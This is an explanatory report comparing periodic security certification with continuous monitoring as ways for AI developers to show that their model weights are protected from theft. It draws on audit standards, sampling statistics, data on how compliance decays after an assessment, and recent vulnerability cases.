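# Periodic security certification and continuous assurance for AI developers

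## What security assurance means for an AI developer

Security assurance is confidence, backed by evidence, that an organization protects what it claims to protect. For a company that develops advanced AI models, much of this protection concerns the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Customers, regulators and governments may want the weights kept safe, but they cannot see into the company's systems, so they depend on evidence from others. An assessor can inspect the company at intervals and issue a certificate, or the company's systems can produce data about their own state every hour or every minute for an outsider to monitor.

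Periodic certification and continuous assurance are both familiar from ordinary information security. The unusual case is when the outsider receiving the assurance is a foreign government that has agreed with the developer's own government to limit AI, and whose spies might also want the model's weights.

### What a thief gets

A language model turns one text into another through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation that are set by training. Training is far more expensive than running the finished model. RAND (2024), an American research organization that studied how to secure weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) at the time.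 A thief who steals the weights doesn't have to pay for the training, data collection or research that produced them, but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when the thief runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

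Stealing a model means copying its files, so the developer keeps the originals and customers notice no change. The developer cannot repair the damage afterwards. It can change a stolen password, but training a new model leaves the stolen one working as well as before. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

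The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which gives defenders some help. A transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. But developers sell access to their models online around the clock, so they can't simply keep the weights on computers with no network connection.

### Who might try

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. The classes range from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, and many involve little hacking, such as bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company.

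RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes SL1 as stopping amateurs, SL3 as stopping crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as meant for a company that is a state's priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but noted that no company states its level publicly.

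Companies now treat espionage by states as a current threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", which is an example of the candidate placement RAND describes. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

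The public cases are less clear-cut than the warnings. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of using a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The employee was not charged with foreign espionage, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). In 2024 the Department of Justice accused a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with companies in China. US agencies have also accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).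 Distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability without the weights ever leaving the developer.

None of these cases involves a state caught copying a leading model's weights. That is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Three claims about one access list

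An AI developer might keep its model weights in a single storage system. Twelve accounts are allowed to read the files, and company policy requires two managers to approve any new account before it is added. That rule is a control, meaning a single protective measure. An outsider could ask whether the control exists, whether it works now, or whether anyone has reached the weights without permission. These are separate questions about whether the company is secure, and they can have different answers and need different evidence.

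Suppose an assessor visits on March 1. She reads the policy, compares the list with staff records, asks for the approvals behind recent additions, and tries to add a test account with only one approval. Every check passes, so she issues a certificate. This is point-in-time certification, an assessor's statement that controls met a standard on a given date or, if the assessor also sampled older records, over a past period. The certificate is good evidence that the control exists and fair evidence that it worked up to March 1.

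On March 10 a training job fails overnight. To restart it, an engineer adds an account through an emergency route that skips the second approval. He means to remove the account later but forgets. The system has now departed from the configuration that the assessor saw, which is drift. A required control has also stopped working, so a lapse has begun, whether or not anyone exploits it. Drift can occur without a lapse; if a second person had approved the account, the configuration would still have changed, but the engineer would have broken no rule. If the assessor returns the next March 1 and finds the account, the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the lapse until the verifier learns of it, is 356 days. If the engineer remembers in February and deletes the account, the assessor may never learn of the lapse unless she reads the history of changes.

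A program could instead compare the list with the approvals on file every hour and send the result to someone outside the company. This is called continuous monitoring, which means repeated, mostly automated checking at short fixed intervals or as events occur. The records it uses, such as access logs, scan results and alerts, are called security telemetry. The program would detect the unapproved account within an hour, so the hourly results are much better evidence than the certificate is that the control works now.

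Automated checks are less useful for determining whether the right controls exist in the first place. A program can test an access list against a rule requiring approval from two managers, but it can't judge whether the rule is sensible or whether the managers read what they approve. It will also miss a second copy of the weights left on a test server with no access list. RAND's study includes extra, less secure copies among its attack routes. An assessor who interviews staff might hear about the test server.

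Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would keep periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and use automated monitoring for fast changes such as configuration drift. They would also add reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident.

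### The claim that nobody got in

Suppose that on June 2 an intruder takes over the forgotten account and copies the files out of the company. The unauthorized access is a compromise, and the copying is exfiltration. The hourly check would have helped by exposing the lapse in March. But if the intruder had instead used a login stolen from one of the twelve approved engineers, the weights would still have been taken, even though the list was correct all year and the control worked as designed. Other telemetry, such as a record of how much data each account reads, might catch this.

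An audit or a monitoring feed can directly show only that somebody looked for a compromise and found none, which is better evidence of security the more likely they were to find one. Let *p* be the chance of a compromise during the year, before considering any monitoring results, and *d* the chance that monitoring would catch one. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a compromise occurred in a year without alerts is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 10 percent, for illustration, monitoring that catches 90 percent of compromises lowers the chance to about 1 percent, while monitoring that catches 10 percent lowers it only to about 9 percent. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, the long intrusions typical of states, last for years before anyone discovers them. A year without alerts is therefore much better evidence that ordinary criminals have not broken in than that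 an intelligence service has not.

A developer that learns of a security lapse within the hour can usually fix it before anyone notices. If a compromise has already occurred and terabytes of data are being copied out, learning of it within the hour may let the developer stop the transfer partway. After the transfer finishes, faster detection only gives others more time to prepare for the consequences of the stolen copy.

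Continuous assurance is the up-to-date, justified confidence that an outside party draws from continuous monitoring. A developer that monitors every control each minute but shows nobody the results therefore provides no assurance. The outside party also needs reason to think that the data are genuine and that nothing important is missing. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits that reflect this problem. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

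### Why another state would care

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. It defines verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The verifier is the state or body that seeks this confidence, and the host is the state where the inspected developer operates.

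Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs, or allow a powerful model to run only under agreed safeguards. Leaked weights undermine both kinds of agreement. Inspectors who count chips and check training runs can catch someone who trains a forbidden model, but a thief who copies an existing one needs no training run. Safeguards on use hold only if someone can watch every running copy. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of monitoring critical to many policy goals. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights inside a data center with strong security and monitor that data center closely. They also list securing weights against theft among the mechanisms whose development must start early.

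Poor security at an AI developer in one state can also harm people in another. If a criminal group copies a model from a developer in state A and uses it for cyberattacks, the victims may well live in state B, which had no say in how much the developer spent on security. State A faces the same risk from developers in state B. Each government therefore has some reason to want good security at the other's developers, even if the two states are not friendly.

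That reason does not always hold, because B might prefer A's security to stay weak so that B can take the weights itself. B's preference depends on how much it fears the model spreading to everyone else, compared with what it would gain from its own copy. Scher and Thiergart also mention a future in which international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, because the United States keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around weights. A rival that expected this outcome would have little interest in helping American developers improve their security. The case for mutual assurance is strongest where both sides hold dangerous models and both worry about third parties.

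### Who is asking

The amount of evidence a developer must provide and the consequences of a bad result depend on who asks for the evidence. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches versions for AI.

In one sketch, the US government is the customer and the AI developer is the supplier. A developer that wants to sell to the government submits a security plan, undergoes a third-party assessment and receives an authorization, as in FedRAMP, the existing federal program for cloud services. Regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits follow. The government's main means of enforcement is suspending or revoking the authorization. Because developers can decline to take part, Mitch and colleagues expect limits on how strict the requirements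 can be.

A regulator has legal authority. Mitch and colleagues describe a version for high-risk developers that includes in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection and penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break in with permission. A firm that fails can face graduated penalties and, eventually, an order to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this version highest for both security and burden on industry.

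A rival state that discovers a lapse can complain, retaliate or leave the agreement, but it has no contract to cancel and no court to go to. It also can't treat the host's government as a neutral referee, since Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will be the ones trying to subvert verification. The host has reason to distrust the verifier too. A customer or domestic regulator that learns of a gap in a developer's defenses is unlikely to use it to steal from the company, but the verifier's intelligence service may be one of the attackers the controls are meant to stop. The host would therefore have strong reason to withhold an up-to-date list of failing controls, even though sharing it would be very persuasive evidence of candor.

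## How a periodic certificate is produced and what it covers

Unlike the access list example, which involved only one control, a real audit covers many controls and follows rules written by an outside body. AI developers mostly rely on two sets of rules, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Both are common in business software sales, where buyers want to know that the seller will protect their data.

SOC 2 is a report by accountants. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* explains that the auditor evaluates a company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, under a standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers whether the controls, as designed on a single date, would work if people followed them. A Type II report also covers whether they did work over a period, such as the past six months.

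ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to find and deal with security risks. A certification company checks that the system exists and works, then issues a certificate valid for three years, according to BSI's *How to get certified to ISO/IEC 27001*.

### From scope to opinion

In a SOC 2 examination, the audited company's management first writes a description of the system and signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are well designed. For a Type II report, management also asserts that the controls worked throughout the period. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor then gives an opinion on those statements. The system is generally one that provides services to customers,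 so the examination need not cover the whole company. Management can also exclude its subcontractors' controls, which auditors call the carve-out method. A developer that keeps model weights on rented servers could carve out the hosting provider's data centers, and a reader would then need the provider's own report to learn who has physical access to the servers.

The choice of standard also determines what counts as success. A SOC 2 auditor assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its "service commitments and system requirements". The commitments are promises to customers, and an AI developer's business customers mostly care that their prompts stay private and the service stays up. Few would ask the developer to promise that a foreign intelligence service won't get the model weights. Many controls, such as rules on who can log in, protect both customer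 data and the weights, but a developer could earn a clean report without the auditor ever considering theft of the weights by a state.

For ISO 27001, the company likewise defines the boundary of its management system and lists the controls it chooses to apply. The audit usually has two stages. In Stage 1 the auditor reviews documents and readiness, according to ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*. In Stage 2 the auditor looks for records showing that people do what the documents require.

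Auditors ask for fairly routine evidence. In an example from Strike Graph's *SOC 2 Type 2 population and sampling guide*, the auditor reads the list of new hires, picks some names and asks for their background checks. To test access to internal systems, the auditor would ask for a list of every grant of access during the period, pick some and ask to see the approvals. Linford & Co, an American audit firm, describes several ways to choose a sample, such as using random numbers or taking every tenth item. It also warns that asking staff about a control, or having them walk through it, is not enough to test every control.

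The auditor picks her sample from a list that the company supplies. In *SOC 2 Challenges*, Moschella counts producing a complete list among the two biggest challenges that clients face in these audits. The engineer who restarted the training job in March skipped the second approval, so his account would be missing from a list of completed approvals, and the auditor could not pick it however large her sample. She could pick it if she sampled from the storage system's own record of new accounts.

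When a test fails, the auditor records an exception. A SOC 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, so readers can see even the exceptions that the auditor judged too minor to change the overall opinion. ISO 27001 auditors sort failures into major and minor nonconformities. According to Schellman, an American certification firm, a company with a major nonconformity needs an acceptable plan, evidence of correction and evidence of remediation before it gets the certificate. The evidence of remediation isn't required before certification if the nonconformity is minor. In the access example, correction would mean deleting the forgotten account, and remediation would mean changing the emergency route so that the failure can't happen again. If the auditor classed the failure as minor, the company could be certified before it changed the route.

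### What a sample of 25 can show

Suppose a developer granted access to internal systems 1,000 times during the audit period, and 20 of those grants, or 2 percent, were improper. The auditor picks 25 at random. Each has a 98 percent chance of being proper, so the chance that she sees no improper grant is about 0.98^25, or 60 percent. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, calls this kind of risk "the risk of assessing control risk too low".

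Auditors use small samples. Linford & Co give the example of a company with 389 employees, all of whom must attend security training. The auditor first checks 25 of them. If one missed the training, she extends the sample to 40, and if she finds another, she extends it to 60. If she finds a third, she stops testing and concludes that the control is not working.

When a sample of 25 contains no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 11.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, according to an AICPA table reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. A companion table gives a limit of 8.8 percent at 90 percent confidence, meaning that if the true rate were 8.8 percent, one in ten samples of 25 would still contain no failures. At the same 90 percent confidence, the limit is 9.4 percent for one failure in 40 and 8.7 percent for two in 60, so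 it is roughly the same at all three points at which Linford & Co's auditor could pass the control.

In effect, she is testing whether the control fails less than about one time in ten. Under her procedure, a control that fails 10 percent of the time passes about one time in eight, while a control that fails 2 percent of the time passes roughly nine times in ten. That standard is reasonable for security training but much less reassuring for access to model weights, where a thief needs only one bad account. If one of the 1,000 grants is improper, a sample of 25 has a 2.5 percent chance of including it.

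Increasing the sample size improves assurance slowly. The auditor needs about 150 items with no failures before she can put the failure rate below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single bad grant among 1,000, she would have to check 950 of them, so she might as well check them all. A program can do that easily, and so can a person if the list is short. For example, an auditor whose scope included the weight store could read all twelve of its approved accounts in one sitting.

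Manual controls that are performed infrequently have a similar problem. For a monthly check, Linford & Co would test three months of the year and treat any failure as a failure of the control. If staff skipped the check in one month, the auditor would have a one in four chance of picking that month.

### When the evidence stops

A Type II report covers months of operation, so it is much better evidence than a Type I report that the company follows its own rules. But an auditor who finds that a control worked from July to June has not tested whether it worked the following July. The reader can only assume that the company carried on as before, and that assumption gets weaker as time passes and the company changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that put major AI model releases roughly 110 days apart,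 so a twelve-month audit period may span three releases.

The report also takes time to write. Google issues its main SOC 2 reports every quarter, each covering twelve months, and the report for a period ending on January 31 is due in late March. For the time since the period ended, Google provides bridge letters that summarize material changes or problems. Google's own management writes these letters, and they don't include an auditor's opinion.

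The expiry date on an ISO 27001 certificate is a deadline for the next full audit, not a promise of security until then. Between full audits, the certifier makes shorter surveillance visits. The accreditation rule, quoted by the IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, requires a visit at least once a calendar year except in recertification years, with the first no more than twelve months after the certification decision. Read literally, the rule would allow visits in January of one year and December of the next, almost 23 months apart. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* also discusses a recertification postponed from December 1 to January 15, which leaves a whole calendar year without an audit.

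### What the leading developers hold

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces a SOC 2 Type II report for July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The auditor tested controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The previous report covered January to June 2025, so there is no gap between the two periods. In early December 2026, though, the newest evidence in the latest report was five months old.

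OpenAI also lists what its audits cover in *Product compliance status* (July 28, 2026), which names eight products for businesses, schools and other organizations. SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701 cover six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models.

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The list gives no audit periods and refers customers to a separate portal for copies. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which is valid from April 9, 2026 to April 8, 2029, describes Claude for Enterprise and the API as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment".

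Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, but its parent organizes audits around Google's services. A scope table updated on July 16 lists the Gemini app, Gemini Code Assist and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform under both ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (Google Cloud, 2026). By Google's schedule, the latest SOC 2 report available in early December 2026 for its main cloud services would cover August 2025 to July 2026. Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app also hold ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls, so the certificate is little evidence of whether model weights are safe.

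### Are the research clusters in scope?

The machines that serve customers must have access to the weights of released models, because they run those models to answer requests. Those copies probably sit inside an audited boundary, although the public documents don't show which controls on them the auditors tested. The same may not be true of unreleased models, whose weights sit on the clusters where researchers train and test them. A thief would presumably want these weights most, because they belong to the newest models.

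The public documents do not show whether the audits of any of the three developers cover these clusters. OpenAI's list includes only products. Google's table lists neither Google DeepMind nor any research cluster, and the Texas certificate refers only to Anthropic's production environment. The audits could still cover some of the controls that protect the clusters. For example, if researchers and product engineers log in through the same system, an auditor who checks that departing staff lose their accounts is testing a control that protects both the clusters and the products. The full SOC 2 reports describe the audited system and might show whether it includes the clusters, but SOC 2 rules restrict them to readers who know the system, such as customers, business partners and informed regulators.

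Most research clusters may fall outside the scope of a SOC 2 examination, because the examination normally concerns a system that serves customers, and a research cluster serves the developer's own staff. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that external assurance of AI developers covers controls across the whole organization, and they think it largely leaves out the risks of using models internally before release.

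A developer that wanted to show more could already use the AICPA's separate SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which generally covers an organization's entire security program and produces a report that anyone may read. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audits of AI developers to cover internal use of models and company-wide information security as well as public products.

### What a visit does well

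Most of these weaknesses concern how companies use periodic audits today. Some things are hard to do any other way.

An assessor on site can follow up on an odd answer. If she asks an engineer what he does when a training job fails overnight and the second manager is asleep, she may quickly learn of an emergency route, even if the data she was given has no record of it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff, read governance records, and set their own criteria instead of just checking the approach the company picked.

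Penetration testing is also easier to do occasionally than constantly. Testers work under agreed rules about targets, dates and when to stop. They might try to copy a large dummy file out of the system that stores the model weights, to see whether anyone notices. Constant mock attacks could interrupt service and lead defenders to treat real alarms as drills.

Finally, a visit can limit who learns the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Gomez and colleagues discuss clean rooms and time-limited access. Auditors still remember what they saw, and Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper technical access improves an audit but raises the security risk. But a few people in a room for two weeks are easier to vet and watch than a permanent stream of data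 to an outside server, where an archive worth stealing might build up.

A company that knows the date of a visit can tidy up beforehand. Sampling old records reduces this problem, because a company can change its current practices more easily than its records of past ones.

### Who chooses the scope and who pays

The audited company usually hires and pays the assessor. An assessor who finds too many problems may lose the client, since the company can look for another assessor. Certification firms take precautions against this. Schellman, for example, has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality. The commercial relationship still affects how certifiers behave. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) describes certifiers that issued certificates for one year instead of three, partly to make sure that clients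 paid for the next audit. The accreditation body ruled that the certificate must show the full three-year cycle.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want an official body to audit the auditors, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

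These measures would help with biased judgment, but the choice of scope seems the more serious problem for model weights. Even an honest auditor gives no opinion on a cluster that management left out of the system description. The scope problem is also easier to fix, at least on paper. A large customer, a regulator or the parties to an international agreement could write the scope themselves and name every system that holds weights, with little change to the auditor's methods.

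## How quickly security decays after an inspection

Even if an auditor examined every system that holds model weights, her findings would start to go out of date the day she left. Engineers change the systems, researchers discover flaws in the software, attackers get better, and the people who ran the controls take other jobs. These changes happen at different speeds, and an inspector can foresee some better than others.

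### Four causes of decay

The forgotten account on the access list is an example of drift inside the firm, which is the easiest cause of decay to foresee. The assessor can't know when a training job will fail, but if she finds the emergency route, she can expect someone to use it. She can also ask how often engineers change the system and what checks they run on each change.

Security can also get worse when nobody changes the system. Most large programs contain unnoticed mistakes, and a few of these would let an outsider break in. Such a flaw is already there on the day of the inspection, but it does little harm until somebody finds it. Then every machine that runs the software becomes less safe. The assessor can't name the flaw in advance, but she can be fairly sure that one will turn up, and she can check whether the company knows what software it runs and how fast it installed recent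 fixes.

Attackers may become stronger while the system and the list of known flaws stay the same. Each of RAND's security levels assumes a certain class of attacker. If criminals learn to do what only intelligence services could once do, a company can keep every control it had and still be less secure. An inspector can predict that attackers will improve, but can hardly predict how fast. She can at least record which attackers she assumed, so that readers can judge when that assumption is out of date.

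The remaining cause is turnover of staff and suppliers. For example, the employee who runs the monthly scan for known flaws may move to another team without anyone taking over the job, or a hosting company may hire a new subcontractor. An assessor can ask who would do each task if the usual person left, but she can see much less of the suppliers, especially if management has excluded them from the report's scope.

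Drift and turnover often cause a lapse in compliance, which a later check can catch, but a new flaw or a stronger attacker may raise the risk of theft without causing one. If the standard allows 30 days to install an urgent fix, a company that takes 20 days is compliant the whole time, even if attackers can get in on day 2. An auditor could return every month and find full compliance each time while the risk rose.

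### Firms that passed and then slipped

The closest direct measurement of decay comes from businesses that handle payment cards, which must show once a year that they comply with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Some also have an interim assessment several months before the annual one. Verizon, an American telecommunications company whose consultants carry out such assessments, collects the interim results. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the share of organizations that had every required control in place and the average share of controls that were missing.

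| Year of assessment | Organizations fully compliant | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The version of the standard in force in 2023 had 12 main requirements, divided into 252 detailed ones, and an organization had to meet every one that applied to it to count as fully compliant. Nearly all the organizations had passed an earlier assessment, so many of the failures were probably controls that had once worked and later stopped. Other failures may have come from new systems, changes to the standard, or problems that an earlier assessor missed.

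The results before 2015 were worse. According to the trade publication Digital Transactions, 92.5 percent of organizations failed the interim assessment in Verizon's 2013 report, 88.9 percent in the 2014 report and 80 percent in the 2015 report. The pass rate then rose from one in five in the 2015 report to nearly half among organizations assessed during 2015. Companies rarely improve that quickly, so the rise may partly reflect a change in which organizations Verizon studied.

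The sample later shrank. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reports that Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database around 2017, but the 2023 percentages fit a sample of only about 63. In a sample that small, 14.3 percent is nine organizations, and the true share could plausibly be from 8 to 25 percent. The data came from six assessment firms working in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and Verizon doesn't claim that the data represent all card businesses. It attributes part of the decline since 2020 to the smaller number of reports during the pandemic, and thinks the work of moving to a new version of the standard probably contributed to the 2023 result.

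Fewer organizations were fully compliant in 2023 than in any other year in the table, but the average share of missing controls was lower than in 2016, the best year for full compliance. If each of the 252 detailed requirements had failed at random 4.5 percent of the time, only about one organization in 100,000 would have been fully compliant, yet one in seven was. Some organizations must therefore keep every control in place while others miss many, perhaps because one overstretched team is responsible for many controls. The average rate of decay is thus a poor guide to any particular company, including an AI developer.

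### Which controls slip first

Some controls last much better than others. In 2023, 90.5 percent of the organizations still met every rule on encrypting card data in transit, and 87.3 percent still met every rule on limiting access to people who needed it. Only 60.3 percent met every rule on logging and monitoring, and 47.6 percent met every rule on regular security testing. Testing had the lowest rate every year from 2014 to 2023.

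A plausible reason is that encryption keeps running once an engineer has set it up, while testing requires someone to repeatedly run scans, read the results and fix what they reveal. *Payment Problems*, an article in Security Management magazine on the 2019 results, reports Verizon's explanation of why companies struggle with scans for known flaws. Staff change responsibilities and nobody supervises the handover. Some companies wait until the month before a clean scan is due, then find serious problems that they can't fix within the 30 days allowed. Others still use technology that its makers no longer support.

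An assessor of an AI developer could use this pattern to decide what to recheck soonest. She might expect the stored weights to remain encrypted through a busy year, but worry more about whether anyone still reads the access logs.

These percentages measure compliance with version 3.2.1 of the payment card industry's standard, which the industry retired in March 2024 in favor of version 4.0. It planned to make 4.0.1 the only supported version from the end of that year. The new versions put more emphasis on evidence that controls keep meeting their purpose. Verizon's 2024 report, which the company expected to be its last analysis of the old version, came too early to show whether this would help.

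### Attack and repair

The payment figures mostly reflect what happens inside organizations. For newly found flaws, security depends largely on whether defenders can repair the software before attackers reach it.

Companies often can't repair a flaw before attackers use it, because no fix exists yet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to minus 7 days in 2025. This means that attackers on average started using a flaw a week before the software's maker released a fix. A few extreme cases can lower a mean considerably. It would also be minus 7 days if attackers first used nine flaws one day after the fix and a tenth flaw 79 days before it, so the figure doesn't show that attackers usually arrive before the fix. It also leaves out flaws that no one exploited. But it does suggest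 that a company that installs every fix on the day of release will still be exposed to some attacks.

Most organizations are much slower than that. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are usually the most urgent to fix. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the short version of its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The 26 percent figure covers more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

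Qualys, a security company that supplied repair records for Verizon's study, gives a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to repair. The company's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) also reports that 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent the year before. The two medians probably measure different things. Suppose a company has the same flaw on 100 servers and repairs 90 of them in the first week and the last ten after six weeks. Half of the individual cases close within days, but the company takes six weeks to fix the flaw completely. Since a thief may need only one unrepaired server, the longer median is more relevant to protecting model weights.

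Defenders slowed down even though they did more work. Abbasi reports that organizations closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the number of cases grew by 78 percent, to 527 million. He concludes that only automated repair can keep up, though his company sells security software and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Verizon's researchers, quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*, more tentatively suggest that there may be a limit to how fast organizations can repair flaws, because even the best fix only 30 to 40 percent of cases in the first week after detection.

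Problems at suppliers can last much longer. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, and it tracked how quickly such companies fixed security problems in their cloud accounts. They fixed half of their multifactor authentication problems (those involving a second proof of identity besides a password) within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions. If a developer's assessor found such a weakness at a supplier, it would have a roughly even chance of still being there eight months later.

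### Intruders who were already inside

An inspector's finding can also be wrong from the start if an intruder got in before the visit. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time (how long an intruder is inside before anyone notices) was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

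The longest cases involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers plant on network equipment, where it stays hidden for nearly 400 days. Such equipment usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, and the backdoor often survives a restart. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so they have no record of how an intruder first got in. An annual assessor who reads those logs sees about a quarter of the year. Dwell times also exclude intruders nobody has found yet, so the true times for espionage may be longer.

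### A flaw that nobody had introduced lately

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) lists the affected versions as 5.4.0 to 8.5.11, and *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws were more than a decade old. An inspector who visited in September would have had good reason to pass a server running the newest version of PHP, even though it was vulnerable.

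Researchers found several bugs in PHP's code in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody seemed able to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers also knew of the issue. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks. The bugs hadn't changed since 2024, but people had become better at exploiting them. Even a thorough inspector who read the old bug reports in 2025 would probably have concluded that the bugs were harmless.

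Word of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. The first attempts to exploit them came on October 17, four days before the fix was released, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes how people who ran servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had installed.

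An inspector could have foreseen that confusion by picking any common piece of software, asking the company to list every machine that ran it, and timing the answer. In the payment card data, companies had particular trouble keeping an inventory of their systems. Assessors found 25.4 percent of the controls under that requirement missing in 2023, up from 11.4 percent a year earlier.

Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted. OffSeq recorded attack attempts from only nine addresses in its first 48 hours of observations, although it watched a small set of decoy servers that nobody could actually break into. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The limited damage is weak evidence that servers were safe before the fix, because attackers had little time and defenders were on alert.

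Installing the fix didn't keep the attack route closed either. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened it. A company that had patched promptly and passed a check in October might have needed another fix a month later.

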